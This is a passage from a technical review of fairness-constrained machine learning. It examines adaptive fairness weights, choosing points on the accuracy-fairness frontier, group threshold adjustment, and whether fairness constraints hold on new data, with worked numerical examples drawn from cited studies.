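where F_t is the fairness loss at level t and η is a small step size. Chen and colleagues explain that if fairness has not improved enough from one level to the next, the weight λ_{t+1} "is decreased, making fairness more critical". This contradicts their objective, in which a larger weight makes fairness more important. It also contradicts the formula, which simplifies to

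λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × F_{t+1}/F_t

The two losses have the same sign, so their ratio is positive and the weight always rises from one level to the next.

The paper defines F in two ways, and only one makes the weight rise by the right amount. The training section defines F as minus the adversary's prediction error, which rises as fairness improves. If that error rises from 0.5 at one level to 0.6 at the next, F goes from −0.5 to −0.6 and the weight rises by 1.2η. With no improvement it rises by only η, so the weight increases more when a larger increase is less needed. The theoretical section uses a positive loss, which falls as fairness improves. If the loss falls from 1.4 to 1.2, the weight rises by 0.86η, which is less than the η for no improvement and matches the stated aim.

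The mistake may have barely affected the results, because the weights rise by roughly η per level in both versions. In the test below, the gap measures how differently the system distributes its top ten recommendations between men and women, and accuracy is a ranking score (higher is better).

| Level | Gap | Accuracy | Gap without adaptive weights | Accuracy without adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
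| 1 | 0.271 | 0.202 | 0.280 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.200 | 0.279 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.198 | 0.283 | 0.207 |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.278 | 0.206 |

The gap falls at every level with adaptive weights but hardly changes without them, presumably because every level then has the same weight. This comparison shows that the levels need different weights, but not that the weights need to adapt. An evenly spaced set, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, might work just as well, but Chen and colleagues did not report testing one.

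They also add a penalty whenever the adversary predicts a user's gender better at a stricter level than at a looser one. This penalty is only one term in a weighted sum, so training can accept a worse result for some users if that improves the other terms enough. It therefore doesn't guarantee, as they say it does, that fairness never gets worse for any user.

### Compared with separate models

A single model does not always save time. The recommender's training time, calculated by multiplying the reported time per epoch by the reported number of epochs, is 36 seconds on a film dataset with a simple base model, compared with 135 seconds for the fastest alternative. On a music dataset with a more complex base model, it is 989 seconds, compared with 623. YODO saves far more time, partly because its comparison assumes 100 trade-offs, while the recommender has five.

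YODO and the hypernetwork accept any α between 0 and 1, whereas the recommender has only its five levels. Its least strict level was about 3% less accurate than the same level without adaptive weights, so even a user who cares mainly about accuracy loses some of it.

In Han and colleagues' experiments, YODO's frontier mostly matched the frontier of 20 separately trained models. On Adult and CelebA, it included models that were both fairer and more accurate than one trained without a fairness term. YODO's frontier was also smoother, especially on CelebA. This is partly because neighbouring models on YODO's line have nearly the same weights. Separate runs differ partly by chance, so their frontier can be jagged even when the underlying trade-off is smooth.

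Sakata and Fukuchi give a less favourable account of single models. They tested YOTO, a network that receives the desired trade-off as an extra input, and cite evidence that such networks must be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones. They compared it with EPO and FairBiNN, which both need a new model for each setting, and with their own method, which learns features once and then adjusts each group's decision threshold. They used ten settings and five runs on each of four datasets, including UTKFace, which contains face images.

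Each cell below contains two scores. The first is the area of the accuracy-gap plot that a method's points dominate, so higher is better. The second grows when some settings give poor results, so lower is better.

| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | Learned features and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.77, 0.46 | 0.69, 0.38 | 0.61, 0.32 | 0.82, 0.23 |
| UTKFace | 0.85, 0.44 | 0.89, 0.26 | 0.75, 0.16 | 0.86, 0.10 |
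| Adult | 0.72, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.43 | 0.80, 0.25 |
| COMPAS | 0.82, 0.22 | 0.84, 0.22 | 0.64, 0.37 | 0.82, 0.14 |

YOTO had the lowest first score on every dataset, so its best models were worse than those of the other methods. On the two image datasets, however, its second score was better than those of EPO and FairBiNN. Separate training reached better points there, but some settings gave poor results. The first score matters more to someone who can train many models and discard the failures, while the second matters more to a user who has to trust whatever setting they choose.

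### Does the control move the gap in order?

An adjustable model is much less useful if a stricter setting sometimes produces a larger gap. The proof that a larger penalty coefficient cannot produce a larger gap assumes perfect training. In practice, training may miss the minimum, use a surrogate, or produce a model that behaves differently on test data.

In *FairTrader*, Stempel and Kramer first train a boosted ensemble to predict the sensitive attribute. It gives people higher weights the harder their group is to predict from their other features. In round t, a correct prediction of the group multiplies a person's weight by (1/2)^t and a wrong one by (3/2)^t, so in the third round the factors are 0.125 and about 3.4. A second ensemble then uses these weights to learn the actual task.

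Stempel and Kramer plotted the results in order of an increasing fairness parameter and compared them with adversarial training and the reductions approach. FairTrader's points mostly moved steadily towards less unfairness and lower performance, while the other two methods' next points were harder to predict. Stempel and Kramer call the results preliminary, and they judged the order by eye, without counting reversals or calculating a score.

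On Adult, FairTrader's demographic parity gap varied by 0.33, compared with 0.02 for adversarial training and 0.10 for the reductions approach. On COMPAS, its range was slightly narrower than theirs. Much of the range may be of little use, because a control that gradually turns a good model into a random one also moves the gap in the right order. Stempel and Kramer measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.50 for guessing. FairTrader's lowest values were 0.54 on Adult, 0.51 on COMPAS and 0.50 on German.

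In the other experiments, too, the test gap did not always shrink as the preference vector shifted toward fairness. With EPO on Jigsaw, the gap was 4.9 for the vector that most favoured accuracy, 6.7 for the balanced one and 5.5 for the one that most favoured fairness. CPT's gaps fell at every step on Jigsaw, and on BiasBios they rose only once, from 7.75 to 7.84. Han and colleagues found that the gap gradually fell and the error rose as they raised α on a census income task and on CelebA.

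Moving thresholds is the only one of these controls that guarantees the order. In Sakata and Fukuchi's method, one parameter raises the threshold for one group and lowers it for the other, so the first group's approval rate cannot rise and the second group's cannot fall. The difference between the two rates therefore moves in one direction on any dataset, although it may reach zero at a different setting on new data.

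## Choosing a point on the frontier, during training or after it

A bank that has trained many models, or one adjustable model, still has to decide which setting to use. Suppose it has six models, none of which dominates another. Six simple rules choose six different models:

| Gap | Accuracy | Rule that chooses this model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 90% | Highest accuracy |
| 0.14 | 89.5% | Smallest gap within one point of the highest accuracy |
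| 0.09 | 88.5% | Bend of the curve |
| 0.05 | 86% | Highest accuracy with a gap of at most 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 83.5% | Highest value of accuracy − gap |
| 0 | 80% | Smallest gap |

A maximum gap is a constraint level that the bank applies after training instead of during it. With a limit of 0.05, the bank gets 86% accuracy. If the bank sets a maximum accuracy loss instead, it accepts whatever gap results. With a maximum loss of one percentage point, the gap is 0.14. No model meets both limits, so the bank would have to relax one of them to use both.

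A weighted score is accuracy − w × gap. With w = 1, a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy. The model with a gap of 0.02 scores best at w = 1, and the model with a gap of 0.09 scores best at w = 0.5. Like a fixed penalty coefficient, the score can miss models on non-convex parts of the frontier, but trying another w requires no further training.

The bend of the curve is the point beyond which narrowing the gap further lowers accuracy much more. One way to find it is to draw a straight line between the two end models and take the model farthest above it. The model with a gap of 0.09 is 4 points above the line, and the one with a gap of 0.05 is 3.5 points above it. Although the bank sets no weight, this rule always agrees with a weighted score whose w is the slope of the line, here 0.5. The choice can therefore depend on an end model that the bank would never use.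 If the fairest model had 70% accuracy instead of 80%, the slope would be 1 and the rule would choose the model with a gap of 0.02.

### Comparing whole curves

The area under the frontier can be used to compare training settings instead of single models. If the bank joins its six points with straight lines, the average accuracy along those lines between gaps of 0 and 0.20 is 87.5%. Suppose another learning rate gives models with the same gaps and accuracies of 91.5%, 91%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 77%. The average along its lines is 87.7%, so the new learning rate has the larger area. But a bank with a gap limit of 0.05 would get 85% accuracy with the new rate instead of 86%. It should measure the area only over gaps that it would accept.

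In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the area to decide how small a subgroup could be before training stopped treating it separately. Their subgroups combine several attributes, such as sex, race and age. In one dataset of 1,994 communities, 18 attributes define 262,144 possible subgroups, but only 1,180 occur and only five contain more than 1% of the data. For each cut-off, they plotted accuracy against fairness on validation data, then kept the cut-off with the largest area. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 0.1% of the data for online comments to 30% for a Dutch dataset.

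Their fairness measure multiplies the difference between each subgroup's positive rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the data. A subgroup with 1% of the data and a difference of 0.50 counts as 0.005, the same as a subgroup with half the data and a difference of 0.01. Serious unfairness towards a small subgroup therefore barely changes the area.

Selection rules can also reduce a gap without any fairness method in training. Cruz and Hardt (2023) note in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that the same learning algorithm can produce very different gaps depending on its hyperparameters (settings such as the number of trees). Fairness-aware hyperparameter search methods, such as Fairband (2020), look for settings that do well on both accuracy and fairness.

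### A score for predicting kidney failure

In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a weighted score on medical records to predict which of 67,901 high-risk patients would develop kidney failure in 2019. Of these patients, 2,817 did. The researchers wanted the model to find as large a share of cases among Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients as among white patients.

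Each of the three groups had its own penalty coefficient. The algorithm drew random sets of coefficients, trained a model for each set, and used cross-validation to find the set with the lowest value of

α × (remaining shortfall / original shortfall) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost / (original accuracy − 0.5))

The shortfall is how far a group's true positive rate is below that of white patients. Because the original accuracy was 95%, when α = 0.5, removing a tenth of the shortfall raises the score as much as adding 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, even though that setting sounds like it gives accuracy and fairness equal weight.

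Nakamoto and colleagues tried ten values of α and three ways of combining the groups: weighting them by size, weighting them equally, or counting only the largest shortfall. Some of the results were as follows, with shortfalls in percentage points:

| Selection | Accuracy | Cases found | Black | Asian | Hispanic non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Weighted by size, every α | 95% | 39% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
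| Largest shortfall, α = 0.1 | 95% | 27% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest shortfall, α ≥ 0.4 | 90% | 31% | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Reductions approach, looser limit | 96% | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers counted only five sets of coefficients across the 30 versions of the score, and their table has four distinct results. Weighting by size gave the same model at every α from 0.1 to 0.99, and left a large shortfall for Asian patients, who were only 2% of the sample. Counting the largest shortfall helped these patients, but the model missed more cases overall. How the score combined groups therefore mattered more than α, the setting that looks like the main control.

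The size of the improvement is uncertain. The best result comes from equal weighting according to the text, but from weighting by size according to the table. In another table, the original model has a true positive rate of 38% for both Black and white patients, which would leave almost no shortfall to remove.

Another flaw in the score is that it does not include how many cases a model finds, which was the purpose of the model. Only 4% of the patients developed kidney failure, so a model that flags nobody is 96% accurate, has no shortfall, and would score better than any of the penalized models. The model from the reductions approach would too, although Nakamoto and colleagues reject it because it finds only 14% of the cases.

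### Which checkpoint to keep

The bank faces the same choice within a single training run if it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each epoch. The last checkpoint may be a poor one because the multiplier cycles during training, and Cotter and colleagues' ranking rule can still choose a model that breaks the limit. A feasible-checkpoint rule discards every model whose gap on validation data exceeds the limit, then keeps the best remaining model.

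*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) applied this rule to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. The models predicted income in the Adult dataset without using sex as an input. The fairness budget, τ, limited the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. Training enforced this limit with a multiplier and a growing penalty. After each epoch, the algorithm saved the model if it met the budget on altered validation data and had a lower validation loss than any earlier model that met it. All 30 runs (two kinds of model, five budgets and three random seeds) saved at least one such model.

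The bank must not use test data to choose a checkpoint. Suppose every checkpoint has a true gap of 0.06, and the test set has 1,000 people in each group, about half of them approved. Each checkpoint then has about a one-in-three chance of a measured gap of 0.05 or less. With ten independent models, the chance that at least one appears to meet the limit is 98%. Checkpoints from one run make similar decisions, so the real chance is lower, but choosing the one that looks best still makes the reported gap too small. Choosing on validation data biases the validation gap in the same way, so the bank needs separate test data to measure the chosen model.

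### When limiting one gap widens another

A model can have no demographic parity gap and the largest possible equal opportunity gap. For example, if half of the applicants in each group would repay, a bank could approve exactly the repayers in group A and exactly the defaulters in group B. Both approval rates would be 50%, but the true positive rate would be 100% in A and 0% in B.

Rivas and Frank saw a milder version of this as they tightened the budget. The results below are for altered test inputs. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means a higher rate for men. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases.

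| Model | τ | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.025 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 70.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.015 | 9.2 | −2.7 | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.005 | 0.3 | −19.9 | 59.0% |
| Neural network | 0.025 | 14.8 | 1.8 | 73.1% |
| Neural network | 0.015 | 9.6 | −9.8 | 71.1% |
| Neural network | 0.005 | 2.9 | −22.5 | 67.0% |

For logistic regression, tightening the budget to 0.015 reduced both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. Tightening it further nearly closed the parity gap, but the model then identified a much larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. The exact budget at which the equal opportunity gap reversed is uncertain, because the gap varied by about five points between seeds near that budget.

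The reversal came mostly from a drop in men's true positive rate. On unaltered data, logistic regression with adversarial training alone had an equal opportunity gap of 17.3 points in men's favour. With τ = 0.015, the true positive rate fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 for women, which left a gap of 3.0 points in women's favour. A feasible-checkpoint rule based only on demographic parity would accept all of these models, so preventing the reversal would also require a limit on the equal opportunity gap.

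### How certain is the frontier?

The bank can only estimate its frontier from a sample, so a model may appear to be off the frontier just because the sample was unlucky. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) calculate a range for the smallest achievable gap at each accuracy. They train a single YOTO network, which covers many trade-offs, and test it on calibration data it has not seen.

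The upper end of the range needs few assumptions. Suppose a model has 92.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.05 on a sample of 1,000 people from each group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, there is at most a 2.5% chance that its true accuracy is below 89.5%, and at most a 2.5% chance that its true gap is above 0.11. We can therefore be at least 95% confident that this model achieves 89.5% accuracy with a gap of at most 0.11. The bound is valid even if the model is poorly trained, but it can be very loose. For example, the bank's straight frontier includes a model with 90% accuracy and no gap.

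The lower end is harder to set, because a model's gap shows that a gap of that size is possible but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Taufiq and colleagues have to subtract the unknown distance between their model and the true frontier. They estimate this distance by training a few more models separately and lowering the bound if any of them beats the YOTO network. With two extra models, this changed the bound for 2 of 12 curves. The lower bound can still be too high if both the network and the extra models are far from the frontier. This is a concern because Sakata and Fukuchi found that YOTO's best models were worse than those of other methods.

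Taufiq and colleagues used these ranges to check other methods on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and Jigsaw. They found that 45% of the results from adversarial training were worse than sampling error could explain, compared with 21% for the reductions approach and 2% for separate networks with fixed penalties. Very few results were better than the lower bound. YOTO took 105 minutes to cover the range of trade-offs, while the separate-network approach used 40 models that took 100 minutes each.

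### Moving thresholds instead

A rival view is that the bank should train the most accurate model it can, without considering fairness, and then give each group its own approval threshold.

There is a good theoretical reason for this. Suppose the model's repayment probabilities are exact, and groups A and B make up shares p_A and p_B of the applicants. To reduce a demographic parity gap in A's favour with the least loss of accuracy, the bank should approve applicants whose probability of repaying is above

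1/2 + λ/(2p_A) in group A

1/2 − λ/(2p_B) in group B

This is a rewritten form of the rule that Sakata and Fukuchi build on, and λ is the same multiplier that constrained training is meant to find. With equal groups and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With 900 applicants in A, 100 in B and λ = 0.05, they are 0.53 and 0.25. B's threshold moves further because one more approval changes B's approval rate nine times as much as A's. The bank can find the smallest λ that meets its limit by repeatedly halving an interval, without retraining.

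In *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, Jang, Shi and Wang (2022) developed GSTAR, which estimates how a model's scores are distributed in each group, then finds the thresholds that minimize squared error plus a weighted sum of squared gaps between groups. On CelebA, where the task was to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, GSTAR set thresholds of 0.83 for the gender that the original model favoured and 0.37 for the other. The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.282 to 0.018 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.235 to 0.014, while accuracy fell by 2.2%. The method works poorly when a group has too few examples or when nearly all the model's scores are close to 0 or 1.

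### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt made the strongest experimental case for adjusting thresholds. They argue that earlier comparisons were biased against this method because researchers usually applied it with exactly equal error rates while allowing other methods a small gap, and often compared models that differed in accuracy before any correction.

Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing to solve the second problem. To see how good a fairness-trained model's underlying scores are, they choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. For the first problem, they wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

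They used the five American Community Survey tasks, with four racial groups, and measured the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. On each task they trained 20 types of model, including ordinary learners, the reductions approach and FairGBM, a form of boosting with fairness constraints. Each type had 50 random hyperparameter settings, for 1,000 models per task. Cruz and Hardt then

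1. unprocessed every model and chose the one with the highest accuracy on validation data
2. set new thresholds for that one model at each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01
3. compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The single model with adjusted thresholds matched or dominated every other model on every task, within 95% confidence intervals. The result also held with only two racial groups and on a medical dataset, bringing the total to 11,000 models. The study tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each type of model, so it also indirectly tested hyperparameter search, which did not beat the adjusted thresholds either. Setting the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were ready, while the reductions approach took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting.

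This is strong evidence for tabular data, but it doesn't show that fairness methods are useless in training. On three of the five main tasks, the model with the best scores was trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt reply that such a method must have helped by producing more accurate scores, which thresholds can use. Some tests were also easy, since with two racial groups the most accurate model already had a fairness gap below 0.01 on two tasks. The study covered only equalized odds and did not include νPI, augmented Lagrangians or FairBatch. The confidence intervals on the medical dataset were wide.

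### Where thresholds fall short

The theory depends on accurate probabilities, which boosted trees trained on large tables may estimate more accurately than neural networks do. In tests by Taufiq and colleagues, which used neural networks on data that included images and text, 35% of the results from a post-processing method were worse than sampling error could explain.

Sakata and Fukuchi try to improve the scores before moving the thresholds. Suppose exact parity requires a threshold of 0.7 in group A. If the bank then permits a small gap, it can approve some of the people it had refused. Those just below the threshold are the most likely to repay, so the bank recovers accuracy fastest if many applicants are close to the threshold of the fairest classifier. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model's features to bring applicants closer to that threshold, and report that this consistently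 beats adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary model.

Combining the two approaches does not always help. Jang and colleagues improved most existing fairness methods by adjusting their thresholds afterwards, but *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports that training for fairness up to a set level and then correcting the outputs generally gave results between those of the two methods alone.

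Thresholds can also do harm when there is little to correct. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a threshold method from the Fairlearn software library on data from criminal justice, lending, education and other fields. The method improved 9 of 14 cases that began with a demographic parity gap above 0.2, but worsened 3 of 4 that began below 0.05. The other five large-gap cases also improved when Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the thresholds on held-out data. The method also randomizes some decisions, so identical runs gave different results until Narla fixed the random seed.

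### When the bank cannot use the group

Group thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides. It may not have this information, and in some settings the law may forbid using it. Two applicants with the same probability of repaying can get different decisions because of their group, and a refused applicant can easily challenge this. The sources here do not settle whether such thresholds are lawful for any particular use. Narla describes some of the relevant US laws but leaves their application to lawyers.

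Training methods can use the sensitive attribute during training and leave it out of the final model, as Rivas and Frank did with sex and Nakamoto and colleagues did with race. The bank then needs the attribute only for people in its training and test data. This is the best practical argument for adjusting fairness during training, and Cruz and Hardt's experiment is not evidence against it, because their thresholds depend on race. A model without the attribute can still treat groups differently through features correlated with group membership, so leaving it out does not remove every legal or moral objection.

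Post-processing is possible without the sensitive attribute, but it is weaker. GSTAR can use one threshold for everyone, but Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces both fairness and accuracy. *CAFP* (2026) describes a method that queries the trained model twice for each person and averages the predictions, and it does not need group labels at prediction time. If the two queries differ only in the recorded group, averaging removes the direct effect of the group label but not the effect of income or other features that differ between groups.

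### What people have to decide

An algorithm can estimate the frontier, find the most accurate model under a limit, and calculate how much accuracy a looser limit would gain, but people have to decide which gap matters. Nakamoto and colleagues chose true positive rates because missing a patient who needs treatment is worse than treating one who doesn't. Cruz and Hardt state that their results have no bearing on whether anyone should equalize error rates.

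The effect of even a precise limit depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. A US employment guideline treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Approval rates of 50% and 45% pass this test, while rates of 10% and 5% fail it, although the difference is 0.05 in both cases. US lending law does not adopt the guideline, as Narla points out, so a bank cannot rely on it as its legal standard.

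The same problem arises when a model predicts an amount, such as a credit limit. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) compare people who hold the same rank in their respective groups and adjust the predictions to meet a stated tolerance. Suppose two groups' credit limits differ by $1,000 in the bottom third, $3,000 in the middle third and $8,000 in the top third, and the bank's tolerance is $2,000. If the tolerance applies to the average difference, the best adjustment under squared error leaves differences of $0, $500 and $5,500. If it applies at every rank, the adjustment leaves $1,000, $2,000 and $2,000. The bank has to decide whether to accept a large difference at the top when the average is within the tolerance.

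People also have to decide when to set the limit. Taufiq and colleagues oppose using one limit for every dataset, because meeting it can reduce accuracy slightly on one and greatly on another. They recommend estimating the frontier first, and they call results inside their confidence range permissible. "Permissible" here means only that the model may be close to the best available trade-off at its accuracy. If the most accurate models all have a gap of 0.30, that gap is permissible, however unjust it may be. A bank that looks at the frontier first can also pick whichever limit fits the model it already wanted. As with a cap on slack, publishing a maximum gap before training would guard against this.

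## Whether a constraint met in training holds on new data

A bank that reports a fairness gap of 0.05 could mean any of three numbers:

| Gap | Measured on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gap | Smoothed decisions about the training applicants | 0.03 |
| True training gap | Actual decisions about the same applicants | 0.05 |
| Gap on new people | Actual decisions about other applicants from the same population | 0.10 |

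More data will not make the surrogate gap match the true training gap, but the bank can update its multiplier using the true gap.

The gap on new people can be larger than the training gap even with a perfect surrogate. Suppose a neural network approves half of group A but only 40 of the 100 training applicants in group B. To bring the gap down to a limit of 0.05, it must approve five more people in B. It might learn a rule that also raises approvals among future applicants in B. But a flexible network could instead memorize those five people, and the gap on new people would stay at 0.10. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this fairness overfitting. The gap can also move if the population changes, which the next section covers.

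### How precisely a sample measures a gap

An approval rate p measured on n people has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 people in group B and a rate near one half, the standard error of B's rate is 0.05, as large as the limit on the gap. If group A has 900 people, the standard error of the gap is 0.053. A model with no true gap would then appear to break the limit in about a third of samples, and a model with a true gap of 0.10 would appear to meet it in about one sample in six. Reducing the standard error of B's rate to 0.01 would take 2,500 people from B. Equal opportunity is harder to check because it compares approval rates only among people who repay. With 40 repayers in B, the standard error of their approval rate can be as high as 0.08.

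Small samples also make gaps look too large on average. If the true gap is zero, the measured difference is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but taking the absolute value stops these errors from cancelling. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this for several common measures of differences between groups. For the variance of a rate across groups, they calculate the exact bias:

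expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the measurement. Uncertainty intervals need a second correction because they are usually computed by resampling the data, which adds more noise. In simulations with 100 groups, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true variance at most 15% of the time, while the twice-corrected intervals contained it at least 93% of the time.

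The correction changed the conclusion on the Adult dataset. For a model with 87.3% accuracy, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed across racial groups and across age groups. The corrected intervals for these differences included zero, but some groups were too small for this to show that the model treats them equally.

### How batch noise drives up the multiplier

The problem is worse when training measures the gap on small batches. In batches of 256, with 26 people from group B and 230 from group A, a model that approves half of each group has a true gap of zero but an average absolute batch gap of about 0.08, compared with about 0.09 for a model whose true gap is 0.05.

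If the bank uses these measurements to update its multiplier λ with a limit of 0.05, λ keeps rising even when the model is fair. With a dual step size of 0.01, λ grows by about 0.3 over 1,000 batches, which makes the constraint look infeasible. A fair model can bring its average batch gap down to 0.05 only by giving nearly everyone the same decision, such as by rejecting about 90% of each group, because approval rates near zero or one vary less between batches.

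The absolute value causes this upward drift by biasing every measurement, and damping the updates, as explained in an earlier section, does not remove that bias. If the bank uses two multipliers, one for each direction of the difference, positive and negative errors mostly cancel and both multipliers stay near zero for a fair model. The updates are still noisy, though, and Ramirez and colleagues point out that noisy estimates make multipliers fluctuate instead of settling.

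Several remedies make the measurement itself more precise. For a fair model that approves half of each group, they compare as follows:

| Measurement | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|
| One batch of 26 and 230 people | 0.083 |
| One balanced batch of 128 and 128 | 0.050 |
| Last 400 stored decisions in each group | 0.028 |
| Running average of signed differences, with weight 0.9 on the past | 0.019 |

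The running average must use signed differences, because averaging the absolute gaps would give a steadier number that is still about 0.083. Stored decisions and running averages lag behind the current model because they include results from earlier versions. With 26 people from B per batch, collecting 400 decisions for B takes about 15 batches.

The bank can avoid the noise by measuring the gap on the whole training set before each update. Sohrabi and colleagues did this once per pass through the data in their experiment on the Adult dataset. The drawbacks are that each measurement requires an extra round of predictions and the multiplier changes less often.

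Larger batches are another option. *fairret* (2023) reports that the average fairness loss over batches closely matches the loss on 39,133 examples once batches reach about 1,024, and its experiments use 4,096 to be safe. But that test used an unfair classifier, whose gap between groups rarely changes sign from batch to batch, so taking the absolute value matters little. If group B made up a tenth of each batch, a fair model would still have an average absolute gap of about 0.04 at a batch size of 1,024 and 0.02 at 4,096.

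Batch noise also affects the model's updates. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that a fairness penalty computed from a sample is a biased estimate of the true penalty, which suggests its gradients are biased too. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) rewrites its fairness objective as a sum over examples, so that a random batch gives an unbiased gradient. In an experiment on Adult, *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that its method did almost as well with batches of four as with the full dataset. With batches of one, none of the competing methods beat a naive baseline.

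Meeting a fairness constraint in every batch does not guarantee meeting it overall if the groups' shares vary between batches. Suppose one batch has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, with 60% of each approved, and another has 50 from each, with 40% approved. Neither batch has a gap, but across both, 53% of A and 43% of B are approved. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* proves that keeping the groups' shares constant across batches removes this problem.

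### What the generalization bounds guarantee

Learning theory asks how many examples training needs before its results are likely to hold on new data. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend the standard definition to problems with constraints. They require a learning method to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that satisfies both

error ≤ best feasible error + m

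constrained quantity ≤ ε + m

on the population, where m is a small margin. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses the same definition, with one sample for the objective and another for the constraint.

Chamon and Ribeiro prove that solving the constrained problem on a sample achieves this if the losses are bounded and the number of examples is at least

N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / m²

Here C is an unspecified constant, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class of models can label in every possible way. Learning without the constraint requires the same number of examples, apart from constants, so adding the constraint does not make the statistical problem fundamentally harder.

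The guarantee is for a gap of at most ε + m, so the model may still exceed the stated limit. Halving m takes four times as much data. For a linear classifier with ten features, d is 11. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 5,600 × C examples for m = 0.05 and 140,000 × C for m = 0.01. A class of neural networks with d equal to a million would need 10 billion × C examples for m = 0.01. Each population that a constraint covers needs the full number of examples, so a limit on B's error rate requires that many people from B.

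This first theorem assumes that training solves the constrained problem exactly, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. A second theorem covers the problem that multiplier methods try to solve. It assumes that

- the losses are convex in the predictions and do not change too abruptly
- the network can closely approximate every function in a convex class
- at least one model meets the limits with room to spare.

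If the network can approximate these functions only to within ν, the bound on the error grows by (1 + the sum of the multipliers) × M × ν, where M limits how fast the losses can change, but the bound on the constraints does not grow. The convexity requirement excludes constraints on approval rates computed with a hard threshold, as it does in the later theorem of Elenter and colleagues.

A third theorem covers the algorithm if training nearly minimizes the Lagrangian before every multiplier update. The theorem bounds only the value of the Lagrangian, so a low error could offset a constraint violation in the final model. In their experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers once per epoch without training to convergence in between, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not cover this.

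The constraint that predictions should not change when a person's recorded gender is reversed nevertheless held well on the Adult dataset. Reversing it changed about 8% of an unconstrained network's test predictions, but less than 1% of the constrained network's. This constraint is easier to carry over to new people than equal approval rates, because a network can meet it by ignoring the gender input.

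### One sample for the model, another for the multipliers

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, divide the data in two. The model trains on one half, and the method adjusts the multipliers using the constraint violations on the other. A network with thousands of parameters can memorize individual applicants, but only in the half it trains on. The other half influences the network only through the multipliers, typically one per constraint.

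Some versions of the method limit how many distinct models the multipliers can produce. For these versions, the bound on the difference between held-out and true violations depends on the number of constraints and the size of the held-out sample, but not on the complexity of the model. With one constraint whose values span a range of 1, 10,000 held-out examples, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.023. If the constraint is instead on the approval rate of a group that makes up a tenth of the data, it multiplies each member's decision by ten, which raises the bound above 0.2.

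Cotter and colleagues tested a simpler version without these guarantees on four datasets, averaging over 100 runs. Both constrained methods had access to the same data, but one used all of it for both purposes. Each cell gives the test error and then the largest constraint violation in percentage points, where a negative number means room to spare:

| Dataset | No constraint | All data for both | Separate halves |
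|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2%, 30.0 | 17.3%, 2.2 | 19.9%, −0.8 |
| Adult | 15.6%, 7.5 | 15.6%, 1.1 | 16.9%, 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3%, 4.6 | 35.3%, 3.8 | 37.8%, 0.4 |
| Matching business records | 15.6%, 27.8 | 22.2%, 7.3 | 22.1%, 7.2 |

On the first three datasets, using separate halves of the data reduced the violation but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Part of that increase probably comes from training the model on half as many examples. For Adult and COMPAS, Cotter and colleagues also chose networks that were more complex than necessary, because such networks overfit and show the method's advantage more clearly.

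The method did not help with the business records, where the constraints included a minimum recall (the share of true matches found) of 95% in each of 16 countries. Neither version met all the constraints even on the data that set its multipliers. A variant with the ordinary Lagrangian came close, but its violation on the test data was still about four points. Sampling error could explain much of that. If each country had 100 true matches in the test set and a true recall of exactly 95%, the lowest measured recall among the 16 would still average about four points below 95%.

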